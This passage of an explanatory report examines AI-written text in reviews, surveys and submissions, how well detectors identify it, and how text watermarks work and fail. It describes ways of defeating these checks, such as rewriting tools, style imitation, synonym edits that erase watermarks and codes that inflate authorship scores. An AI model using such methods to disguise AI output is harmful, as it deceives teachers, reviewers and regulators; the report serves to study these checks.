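Sehgal and colleagues did not separate out ratings of AI outputs, so the rate for that work could be well above or below 1%. Ratings made with AI help can distort an evaluation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), paid workers labelled 200 quotations from each of two collections, with five workers per quotation. Some worked unaided, while others first saw labels suggested by a language model. The model scored better when the researchers graded it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, because the suggestions had changed those labels.

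The use of suggestions in that experiment was open. A chatbot could influence a rater who consults it secretly in the same way, and the company paying for the ratings would be less likely to suspect it.

### More text than people can read

AI also creates work for readers because it has reduced the time needed to write a complaint or a paper more than it has reduced the time needed to assess one properly. *The Guardian* (2026), Kommersant's Russian summary of a report in the British newspaper, says a caseworker for Britain's Labour Party estimated that half of the emails received involve AI, up from very few in 2024. Researchers have used the term "agentic flooding" for large numbers of AI requests sent to public bodies.

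Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over requests for such information, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026. In internal messages published by TheStory.ie in *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), one official warned that with very long appeals "you are at risk of missing something or misinterpreting it". Appellants must now use post or a web form with a word limit. Officials recognised that people could still paste AI text into the form, and that the change might shut out those who struggle with technology. Each appeal also costs €50, which may be why the office has seen no sign of automated appeals. A fee discourages mass submissions now that AI has made them easy to write, but it also deters people who care about an issue and can't afford to appeal.

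Submissions to ICML grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AI may explain only part of this growth, but reviewers had to handle all of it, and those who broke the AI rules often blamed their workload. Overload can therefore cause peer review to fail when tired reviewers have a model read the papers for them.

Overloaded readers may also approve work without examining it. Prolific's approval rates fit that pattern, since a researcher's approval gave almost no indication of whether AI had helped. But researchers may approve nearly everything out of habit or to avoid disputes, so overload may not be the cause.

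Another shortcut is to rely on reputation, as the employers on Freelancer.com did, but this works only while reputations are hard to fake. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) describes Project Rachel, an experiment in which an invented AI researcher published more than a dozen papers, collected citations and was invited by a journal editor to review someone else's work.

### People accused of using AI when they did not

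Readers who know that AI text is common may start to see it in human writing. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each review alleged AI authorship, and Dibia checked a sample by hand. The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category, including gardening and American history.

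At least two of the accusations were false, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Most of the others cannot be settled, and some were probably right. Reviewers of one gardening guide, for example, pointed out that its author did not seem to exist. But 7 of the 36 reviews that clearly alleged AI authorship offered no evidence, and many of the rest pointed to formulaic or shallow writing, which people also produce.

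Readers seem more likely to blame AI for a book's faults when the book is about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also alleged AI authorship, compared with 4.4% of those for non-technical books. Prejudice need not explain the whole gap, since books about AI may contain more AI text. Either way, a person who writes a dull book about AI is more likely to be accused of having AI write it than one who writes a dull book about history.

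The flagged books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, but accusations do more harm when the accuser controls someone's pay or publication. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who thought they had received AI answers, 17 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment. Only five had used a detector, and most of the others went by style or speed, so some honest workers who write blandly or work quickly have probably lost money.

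Detection software can still misclassify human writing as AI-written. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, rejected 178 position papers in 2026, or 18.4% of those submitted to that track, after a detector attributed much of their text to AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that the same detector marked as AI-written about 3% of short reviews that people had written and only polished with AI. Checking a whole paper reduces the risk if the errors are independent. With a 3% chance of a false mark on each of ten passages, more than half would be marked in only about one paper in seven million. But the errors may not be independent, because a detector that misclassifies an author's usual style may do so on every page.

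### Were these checks any good before?

Some of these checks were already weak, and AI may only have exposed their faults. Ramos argues that personal statements should count only as a source of verifiable facts about what an applicant has done. Polished prose always favoured applicants who could pay for an editor or a commercial writing service. Cheap AI help may therefore make admissions fairer, particularly for people whose first language isn't English. Ramos applies the same reasoning to research papers, where good prose exists to make the work clear and reviewers can examine the methods no matter who wrote the text.

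Public consultations were also open to manipulation. *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine* (Techdirt, 2023) recalls that during the fight over net neutrality, years before ChatGPT, American telecom companies hired firms that flooded a regulator with comments under the names of invented and dead people. Until September 2026, anyone commenting on the US government's regulations website could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this and raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026).

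*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that agencies concentrate on the substance of distinct arguments. When AI inflates the count, an official who follows that approach loses little except the time it takes to find the distinct arguments. An inflated count matters more to elected politicians, who have good reason to care how many voters object.

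Peer review could also fail without AI. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught an error that researchers had planted in a paper.

Ramos's argument is convincing about polish, but the freelance market shows that readers could also learn something real about a writer from the writing. Tailored proposals predicted who would finish the job, and little else on the site did. A signal can be unfair to some people and still help the reader choose, so an institution that stops using it needs a better replacement. For personal statements, verified facts may be enough. A teacher who wants to know whether a student can build an argument has no such facts to check and would have to watch the student work or question them afterwards.

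The argument helps least with surveys and with ratings meant to record human preferences. A researcher who asks what people think can't replace their answers with verified facts. Mechanical Turk had poor data long before chatbots, but careless human answers don't justify accepting a model's answers as human opinion.

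## Can software detect AI text where readers cannot?

Software can usually detect AI text if a model wrote all of it from an ordinary prompt and nobody disguised it. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the two best commercial detectors caught at least 97% of such texts overall and marked very little human writing as AI. They miss more when a model imitates a particular writer, and little recent evidence shows how often they mislabel the work of people writing in a second language as AI. They also can't show whose ideas a text contains.

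### How a detector produces its score

A detector gives each text a score and marks it as AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors are classifiers, trained on large collections of labelled human and AI texts to tell the two apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists Pangram and Originality.ai among these. Other detectors measure perplexity, which is how unlikely the words are according to a language model. Low perplexity suggests AI because models tend to produce likely words, but people write predictable prose too, especially in technical fields. GPTZero uses perplexity together with "burstiness", or how much the perplexity varies across the text.

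Raising the threshold reduces false accusations and lets more AI text through. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, ran 16 detectors on the same 5,000 texts. MAGE had an AUROC of 0.913 and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.861. But at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts as AI, MAGE caught 4% of the AI texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 59%. Other studies may also find a lower AUROC than a detector's developers reported. Fast-DetectGPT's developers reported 0.989, while three later studies found 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46.

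### Four detectors and a cap on false accusations

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI with RoBERTa, a free detector trained on text from GPT-2. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models much newer than GPT-2 (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a matching set on the same topics and at similar lengths.

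| Detector | Human texts marked as AI | AI texts missed | AI texts missed after disguise | AI texts missed under a 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | 0–5% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | 26–77% | 100% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 3–37% | 2–21% | 0.8–23% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–2% | 15–95% | over 99% |

The first two columns of results use a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale. RoBERTa missed few AI texts at that threshold only because it marked nearly everything as AI. The ranges cover results from all four models and, for disguised text, from different genres.

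Jabarian and Imas ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. The detector Pangram still identified all the novel excerpts and résumés, while GPTZero missed about half or more of the passages in most genres.

Detectors had more trouble with passages under 50 words. Pangram marked up to 2.5% of the human-written ones as AI, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. OriginalityAI returned no score for some short passages. Pangram missed 22% of the very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but that figure appears to come from only nine texts. Some of the short AI texts were unusually easy to detect. In one, the model declined to write a joke about people with dwarfism and offered other wordplay instead.

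The last column shows what Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. An institution decides what share of human texts it will accept being wrongly marked as AI. It sets each detector's threshold to stay within that limit on a sample of human writing, then compares how much AI text each one misses. This makes detectors with different scoring scales comparable. GPTZero gave very high scores to 0.7% of the human passages, so it could meet a 0.5% cap only by marking nothing. With a 1% cap, it missed at most 3% of AI texts.

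Pangram still missed only 1–2% of AI texts when capped at one false accusation in 10,000, but a sample of 1,992 human texts is too small to confirm a rate that low. One mistake in that sample is a rate of about five in 10,000, which was Pangram's measured rate under the cap. The zero false accusations reported for it in the table are compatible with a true rate of about 15 in 10,000. A university would have to test Pangram on around 30,000 human essays without an error to verify a rate of one in 10,000.

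Pangram cost about two cents for each AI passage it caught, while the panel of five practised readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment cost $10 per article.

### Text by the models of 2026

Epoch AI repeated this kind of test with the detector versions available in June 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero marked none of the passages as AI. Originality.ai marked 19, 16 of them fiction.

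Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 297 passages from short prompts, and no detector missed more than two. The models wrote another 297 after seeing five samples of one author's work and being told to imitate the style. Pangram missed 10% of these, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing they missed 25%, 24% and 29% respectively, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini. Some of these misses were "mixed" verdicts, which might still have alerted a reader. But a student can do this without skill or special software by pasting in five old essays.

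The absence of false accusations is encouraging. But if a detector's errors cluster by writer, the effective sample is 99 people rather than 495 passages, and finding no false accusations among 99 people can't rule out a problem affecting up to 3% of writers. The detector may also perform differently on students and people writing in a second language than on established authors.

### A limit on every detector

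Imitation works for a reason that no improvement in software can remove. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Imagine one lottery that draws texts as people would write them and another that draws texts as a model would. The total variation distance (TV) between them is 0 if every text is equally likely in both lotteries, and 1 if no text could come from both. For any detector,

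AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. The hit rate can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts as AI can catch at most 11% of AI texts. For it to catch 90% at the same false positive rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

The formula doesn't give the size of TV for real writing. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, and found that pattern in experiments with artificial data and versions of GPT-2. Jabarian and Imas's results suggest that TV was still large in 2025 for undisguised text. Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.9979 for every combination of genre and model, which by the formula requires a TV of about 0.93 or more. Using a model to copy someone's style is an attempt to reduce TV.

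Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit is much less restrictive when a detector has more text. Their example is a social media account with many posts. If the posts all come from the same source and are independent samples, the total variation (TV) distance between a human-written collection and an AI-written one approaches 1 as the number of posts grows. They found that the number needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so halving that distance means collecting about four times as much text.

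If the total variation distance between human and AI posts is 0.1, a detector can be right 55% of the time on single posts of either kind. A majority vote over 101 independent posts would be right about 84% of the time, and over 401 posts about 98% of the time. That could expose an automated account. A teacher with one essay has much less evidence, and a longer text helps only if its parts provide new evidence.

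More text by the same person may not help if their ordinary style resembles AI writing. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a novelist, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist working in a second language all write differently.

### Writers at greater risk of a false accusation

The best-known evidence that detectors treat some writers unfairly comes from a 2023 study described by Schnell. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors marked 61.3% of the essays as AI, and 89 essays were marked by at least one detector. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text's words are, and the original essays used predictable words.

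Detectors can avoid this bias. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and reported near-perfect accuracy with no disadvantage for non-native writers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, said its tool showed a gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The paper also notes anecdotal reports that detectors and people mistake autistic writers' styles for AI.

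The accuracy of free detectors still varies widely. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used manuscripts by non-native English speakers from an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 openly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing also changed the results, though the author and content stayed the same. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the originals and 32% of the edited versions as AI, while MAGE's rate fell from 17% to 8%.

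Binoculars, the detector with the 0% rate on the originals, caught only 1.4% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate in Creo and Ranganath's comparison. A detector that flags almost nothing will rarely flag non-native writers' work, so the 0% rate alone doesn't make Binoculars a good choice. Park and colleagues didn't test the commercial detectors, and neither Epoch AI nor Jabarian and Imas reported separate results for non-native writers. A university with many international students should therefore check its detector on their writing before using it.

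### Measuring how much a person contributed

All these tests use texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. In practice, one writer may ask a model to correct the grammar, another may rewrite every paragraph of an AI draft, and a third may supply an argument and let the model write it up. A detector with only two labels has to classify each of these texts as human or AI, and a school's rule may draw the line somewhere else.

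Two papers from October 2026 examine whether software can do better. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, tested a score meant to measure the human share of a text written with AI. The score compares how unpredictable the text is to a language model with and without the person's prompt. If the total unpredictability falls from 100 units to 40 when the prompt is included, the person gets credit for 60%. In earlier tests, the score had ranked kinds of AI help sensibly, from polishing a full draft down to writing from only a subject, and had agreed with 96% of people's comparisons.

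Amin and colleagues defeated the scoring software by adding eight meaningless codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to a prompt that otherwise gave only a title, and asking the model to include them in its article. The average score rose from 55% to 75%, higher than for articles whose prompts supplied the key ideas. Random codes are very hard to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so they raise the score a lot. With one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the software was given the full prompt and 15% when it was given the prompt without the codes.

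Blocking codes would not solve the deeper problem that a saved prompt doesn't show who wrote it. The score measures only how much the prompt helps to predict the text. Suppose a person either thought of the points in a prompt and deserves 80% of the credit, or copied the whole prompt from another chatbot and deserves none. The saved prompt and article are identical in both cases, so any method that sees only these must give the same answer, which will be at least 40 percentage points off in one case.

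Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, tried to find out who supplied the ideas in peer reviews worded by AI. They started with 12,660 human reviews and had models polish them, expand a few human criticisms into full reviews, or write reviews from the paper under review alone. For the first two groups, GPT-4o then compared each AI-written sentence with the human source and labelled its point as human, AI or a mixture.

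Their detector scored 92–94% on F1, a measure that reflects both how many sentences of each type it found and how often its labels were right. After GPT-4o rewrote the AI-worded sentences to remove stylistic and rhetorical clues, the score fell to 66–68%, so much of the original success had come from those clues. Even the lower score may overstate how well the detector works without them, because the researchers left the original human reviews unchanged and some differences in style remained.

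The detector could still use the source of an idea as a clue. About 57% of the human points drew on outside knowledge or the reviewer's experience, compared with 14% of the AI points. Most AI points were generic or already stated in the paper. Models that search the literature may narrow this gap. The detector also relied on neighbouring sentences, and its score was only 53% when one neighbour was from a human and the other from an AI. It was weakest where human and AI ideas were most mixed, which is where an editor would most need help.

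### What a verdict can justify

The best detectors now falsely flag ordinary human prose so rarely that most of the texts they flag are by AI, even if only a tenth of all the texts are. A flag from one of these detectors is a good reason to look further. It can also be enough for a decision that does the writer little harm, such as leaving one answer out of a survey.

Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that NeurIPS used the detector Pangram in rejecting 178 position papers. Pangram's own audits put its false positive rate at about one in 10,000. At that rate, Pangram probably did not mark any wholly human paper among the roughly 970 submissions as AI. But the 178 could include a paper by a researcher who worked out the argument and had a model write it up. Pangram would have been right that the wording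 was AI-generated, but whether the researcher deserved rejection depends on what the rules allowed.

Misconduct cases need even more evidence, since a text's resemblance to AI prose is weak evidence of what a student did. Creo and Ranganath argue that a teacher cannot defend a score alone at a hearing. Their detector, TELL, marks suspicious passages and gives reasons, such as a contradiction in a description of two servers. A teacher can check that the contradiction is there, but human writers also contradict themselves.

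Schnell suggests asking the student to explain an example or defend the argument against a new assumption, and looking at drafts and notes. These checks can also mislead, since a nervous student may explain their own work badly. But they provide evidence about the student that the finished essay doesn't contain. A teacher with other reasons for suspicion could take the same steps when the detector finds nothing, because a student who had a model imitate their old essays may well pass the detector.

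## How do text watermarks work, and what do they prove?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a company puts in its model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but anyone who has the company's secret key can test for it. Finding the pattern in a long passage is strong evidence that the company's model chose at least some of the words, but it doesn't show who supplied the ideas. Failing to find it proves almost nothing, because moderate editing can erase the pattern and many models don't produce one.

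The company that runs a model has to add a watermark while the model is generating text, whereas detectors look for the model's stylistic habits and don't need the company's help. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark some or all of their models' text. Anthropic and OpenAI do so to comply with an EU rule that took effect in August 2026.

### From probabilities to a hidden pattern

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Raschka explains in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. After "The capital of Germany is", "Berlin" has almost all the probability. After "The weather today is cold and", "grey" and "overcast" might each have close to half.

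The draw needs a random number. Computers usually calculate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. A watermark replaces the arbitrary seed with one calculated from a secret key and the words just before the gap (four, in Raschka's account of Claude). Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation at every position in the finished text and check whether the words match the ones the key makes more likely.

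Raschka's example is a short description of a cold day with seven places where two words fit equally well, which makes 128 possible versions. A watermark uses a key, rather than chance, to select one of them. The company doesn't have to retrain the model, because only the step that picks each word changes.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares text watermarking to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels just as random, but someone who knows pi could recognise the digits in a list of the moves. It is also possible to calculate how likely a match is to occur by luck. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the French AI company Mistral's description of its own watermark, gives the example of 12 coin tosses, which would match a given secret sequence by luck once in 4,096 tries.

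### The green list

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the simplest of the well-known methods in 2023. At each position, the software uses the key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green word before calculating the probabilities. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% probability and only "grey" is green, a bonus of two points raises the probability of "grey" to 88%. In another sentence the lists are different, and "overcast" may get the bonus.

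To test a text, someone with the key works out the lists again and counts the green words. If half the words in the vocabulary are green at each position, an unmarked text of n words should contain about n/2 of them. The z score measures how far the actual count, g, exceeds that:

z = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n / 2)

Suppose a 200-word text contains 130 green words. The expected number is 100 and √200 / 2 is about 7.07, so z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or 4.24. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. This example and the other calculations based on it are illustrative.

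The key doesn't depend on how anyone writes, which gives this test an advantage over detectors. A student writing in a second language picks green words no more often than a novelist does, so the false positive rate should be the same for both. Testers can calculate that rate without first collecting thousands of human essays, but they need to count each repeated phrase only once, because the key gives the same result every time the phrase appears.

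Sadasivan and colleagues proved that detectors become useless as models learn to write exactly as people do. A watermark also avoids this limit, because even a perfect imitation of human prose can match a secret key far more often than human prose would.

But the bonus can make factual errors more likely. Suppose "Berlin" is red and the wrong answers, which together have a probability of 0.1%, are all green. A two-point bonus raises their combined probability to about 0.7%, so the model will still almost always answer correctly, but an error is about seven times as likely as it was without the watermark.

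### Choices that stay the same on average

Later methods avoid this by changing individual choices without changing the average. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report on its watermark, gave a simplified example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an interview in China Science Daily. A model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys give "warm" a 70% chance and the other half give it a 30% chance, so across all the keys "warm" still appears half the time.

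SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, gets this result by running a tournament among candidates for the next word. The software draws the candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. It uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and breaks ties at random. With eight candidates, there are three rounds, each with new scores, and the final winner is added to the text.

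A single round with two candidates shows why the scores don't change a word's average chance of being chosen. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. Half the time the software draws the same word twice, and the scores make no difference. The other half of the time it draws one of each. If "grey" has a score of 1 and "overcast" has 0, "grey" wins all of those pairings and its chance rises to 75%. If the scores are the other way round, its chance falls to 25%. If the scores are equal, it stays at 50%. The first two cases are equally common, so the average remains 50%. The average also stays the same when the words aren't equally likely. For example, a word with an 80% chance rises to 96% or falls to 64%, which average to 80%.

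A company normally uses one key for a great many texts, but each new combination of preceding words acts like a new key. The exception is a repeated prompt. If the key determines every word choice, a user who asks the same question ten times may get the same answer each time, even if they wanted ten different story ideas.

Mistral deals with this by keeping several sets of keys and choosing one at random for each request. OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness, measured as entropy, the key may use. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy, and moving the odds to 70/30 leaves 0.88 bits, so the key has used up 12%. The software uses the key to sort the vocabulary into groups and score them. It then moves probability towards the high-scoring groups as far as the limit allows, picks a group, and draws a word from it in the usual way. *textGrain watermarking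 is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) gives the technical details.

*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a common objection that watermarks sacrifice precision because a model should always use the word that fits best. The objection has some force against the green list, which makes some words more likely than the model would. It is much weaker against SynthID-Text, because a model without a watermark also chooses among good words by chance. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. The companies ran these tests on their own products, but the results match the mathematical predictions.

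### Short, predictable and edited text

A watermark needs choices. In the one-round tournament, the average score of the words in a marked text is

1/2 + (1 − S)/4

where S is the probability that two draws produce the same word. An unmarked text averages 1/2. For two equally likely words S is 0.5, and the average is 0.625. If the model is 99% sure of one word and gives 1% to another, the average is only 0.505. A text made up entirely of even choices would reach a z score of 4 after about 256 words, while a text of 99% choices would need about 163,000. Extra rounds strengthen the signal, but no method can mark a choice that the model doesn't have.

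Anthropic's example of a factual passage is a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous book, *Principia Mathematica*. After "Principia", only one word is right, so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. Computer code has the same problem, because a different symbol would often break the program, though programmers' comments in the code leave more freedom. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, designed two watermarks specifically for predictable text such as code. Predictable text remains a problem, however. Qin, Tu and colleagues, in *EntroBench*, compared eight watermarks on seven tasks with three levels of predictability, and found that the methods struggled to perform consistently across the levels.

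In OpenAI's results, watermarks were easier to detect in longer passages. With a target false positive rate of 1%, textGrain's test found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words), as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower.

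If each mark depends on the four preceding words, changing one word can spoil the mark on that word and on the next four. Suppose someone changes a quarter of the words in the 200-word example at random. A mark survives only if its own word and the four before it all stay the same, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The excess of 30 green words falls to about seven, and z falls from 4.24 to about 1. About one in six unmarked texts would score at least that high.

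The next table extends the example to other lengths, assuming that 65% of the words are green before editing. A false positive rate of 1% requires a z score of about 2.3.

| Length of text | z, unedited | z, 10% of words changed | z, 25% of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 200 words | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 800 words | 8.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 3,200 words | 17.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

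A text with a quarter of its words changed has to be about 18 times as long as an unedited one to get the same watermark score. Real edits would often weaken the watermark less than this, because people tend to rework some sentences and leave others alone.

Measured results for OpenAI's textGrain show a similar drop. In 400-token texts, the test detected 92% of the marks before editing, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%, according to 樊. If the scores spread out as they do in the example, these rates imply that about 73% of the signal survived the lighter editing and 37% survived the heavier. The shares in the example are 59% and 24%, so textGrain survives editing somewhat better than the imaginary mark, but replacing a quarter of the words still makes the test miss it in most texts.

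Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that when text is predictable, textGrain's watermark is harder to detect after editing than that of Gumbel-max, an earlier method in which the key completely determines each word choice. For a 10,000-word text in which the model gave its top choice for each word a probability of about 90%, their formulas suggest that a tester would need around 10% of textGrain's marks to survive, compared with around 3% for Gumbel-max. The theory describes how these shares change with length but leaves out constants, so the real thresholds could differ a good deal.

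The gap comes from how textGrain links groups of words to the key, so a later version might reduce it. textGrain's limit on how much randomness the key may use doesn't explain the gap, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a simple method that uses no more randomness and still works in cases where textGrain can't.

### Who marks text, and who can test for it

Google has built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini and released code for its text watermark, according to InfoQ (2026). Other developers can use the code to mark their own models' output, but they can't use it to check text for Gemini's watermark because that would require Google's key.

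Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company has since extended it to many older models, and the watermark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. Neither of the company's two explanations gives a detection rate.

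OpenAI followed in October 2026 and was more cautious. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex by default only in the EU. For business customers who build on OpenAI's models, the mark is off by default, but they can switch it on in any country.

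Mistral published its design in December 2026. With a target false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's, its test detected 91–95% of marked texts 256 tokens long. Mistral reports that this detection rate was higher than those of SynthID-Text and textGrain when all three reduced the variety of the model's answers by about the same amount. Mistral chose the texts and settings for that comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

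Most people can't test for any of these marks, as Stellman (2026) points out for Claude's in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic offers its test to eligible organisations, including regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations individually. Its test reports only whether it found an OpenAI mark, and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation.

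Companies have a reason for this secrecy. If anyone could use the test, Li told 樊, people could keep rewording a text and checking it until the mark disappeared. But this secrecy also means that nobody can confirm a result independently, as ArentFox Schiff points out, because only the company that holds the key can run the test. A student who thinks a positive result is wrong can't have another laboratory check the essay.

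An editor with access to one company's test still can't check a manuscript for other companies' marks, since each company has its own key and often its own method. Running several tests also increases the risk of a false accusation, because each test adds false positives. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, suggests a single public service that would pass each text to all the participating companies' tests. The service would have to set a stricter threshold for each test. To avoid the problem Li describes, it would also have to limit how often people could use it.

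### What a positive result shows

Anthropic says its test can estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. The test can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited.

Suppose a historian writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English. Claude chooses every English word, so the whole translation carries the watermark, even though the historian did the research and wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar concern about press officers who draft a release themselves and use Claude to tidy it up.

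Light proofreading should leave much less of a trace. A model that returns a corrected text generates every word again, but it has hardly any choice about the words it copies. The watermark can attach only to the corrections, and Anthropic expects that these will often be too few for it to be detected. Between proofreading and translation, the signal gets stronger as the model rewrites more. Even so, a tester can't turn the score into a percentage of AI authorship, because a weak signal could come from a human text that a model polished, a model's text that a person reworked, or a short AI passage inside a long human document.

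A watermarked passage can be almost undetectable inside a longer human document. If the 200-word text with 130 green words is part of a 2,000-word document that is otherwise human-written, the whole document has a z score of only about 1.3. Testing each 200-word passage separately would find the watermark, but ten tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, would wrongly flag at least one passage in nearly 10% of human documents.

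OpenAI says its mark also can't establish which account produced the text, who owns it or is legally responsible for it, or whether it is accurate.

How far a positive result can be trusted also depends on the base rate, which for a watermark is the share of texts that carry that company's mark. At a school in Canada, ChatGPT's text normally has no mark. If students there used no AI except ordinary ChatGPT, every positive result from OpenAI's test would be false, however many of them had used it.

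A stricter threshold mostly solves this problem for long, unedited texts. At a z score of 4.24, false positives are so rare that a flagged text probably carries the mark, even when few texts do. A university that got this result for an essay could be fairly confident that the student had used the model. It would still need to find out whether the student had asked for an essay, a translation or a rewrite, and which of these the rules allowed.

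### What a negative result leaves open

Suppose AI wrote a tenth of the essays in a large pile, all of these came from OpenAI with the watermark switched on, and students then replaced a quarter of the words in them. If a test detects 17% of such texts, about 8.5% of the essays that pass it would still be written by AI. Passing would therefore barely change the odds that any one essay was written by AI.

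If the students hadn't edited anything and the test found 80% of the marks, the share would fall to about 2%. That would be useful, but it depends on knowing which company's model the students used and that they didn't edit its text, and in practice a teacher knows neither. The text may also be too short, or it may come from a model that predates the mark. A bare rating copied from a chatbot contains little text for either a watermark test or a detector to examine.

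Models whose weights anyone can download create a larger gap in watermarking. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who runs them on their own computer controls the step that picks each word, so they can leave the watermark out. Many capable models can be downloaded this way, including several of Mistral's.

Researchers have tried putting the watermark into the model's weights. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) reports a test on two small models in which the strongest attack had to reduce text quality to zero on a 100-point scale before detection fell to 50%. The proof behind the method assumes that the attacker doesn't already know how to produce text of the same quality. An attacker who did could ignore the watermarked model. As of 2026, many other models can be downloaded, so watermarking a single model achieves little unless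 most developers do the same.

### Forged marks and the limits of durability

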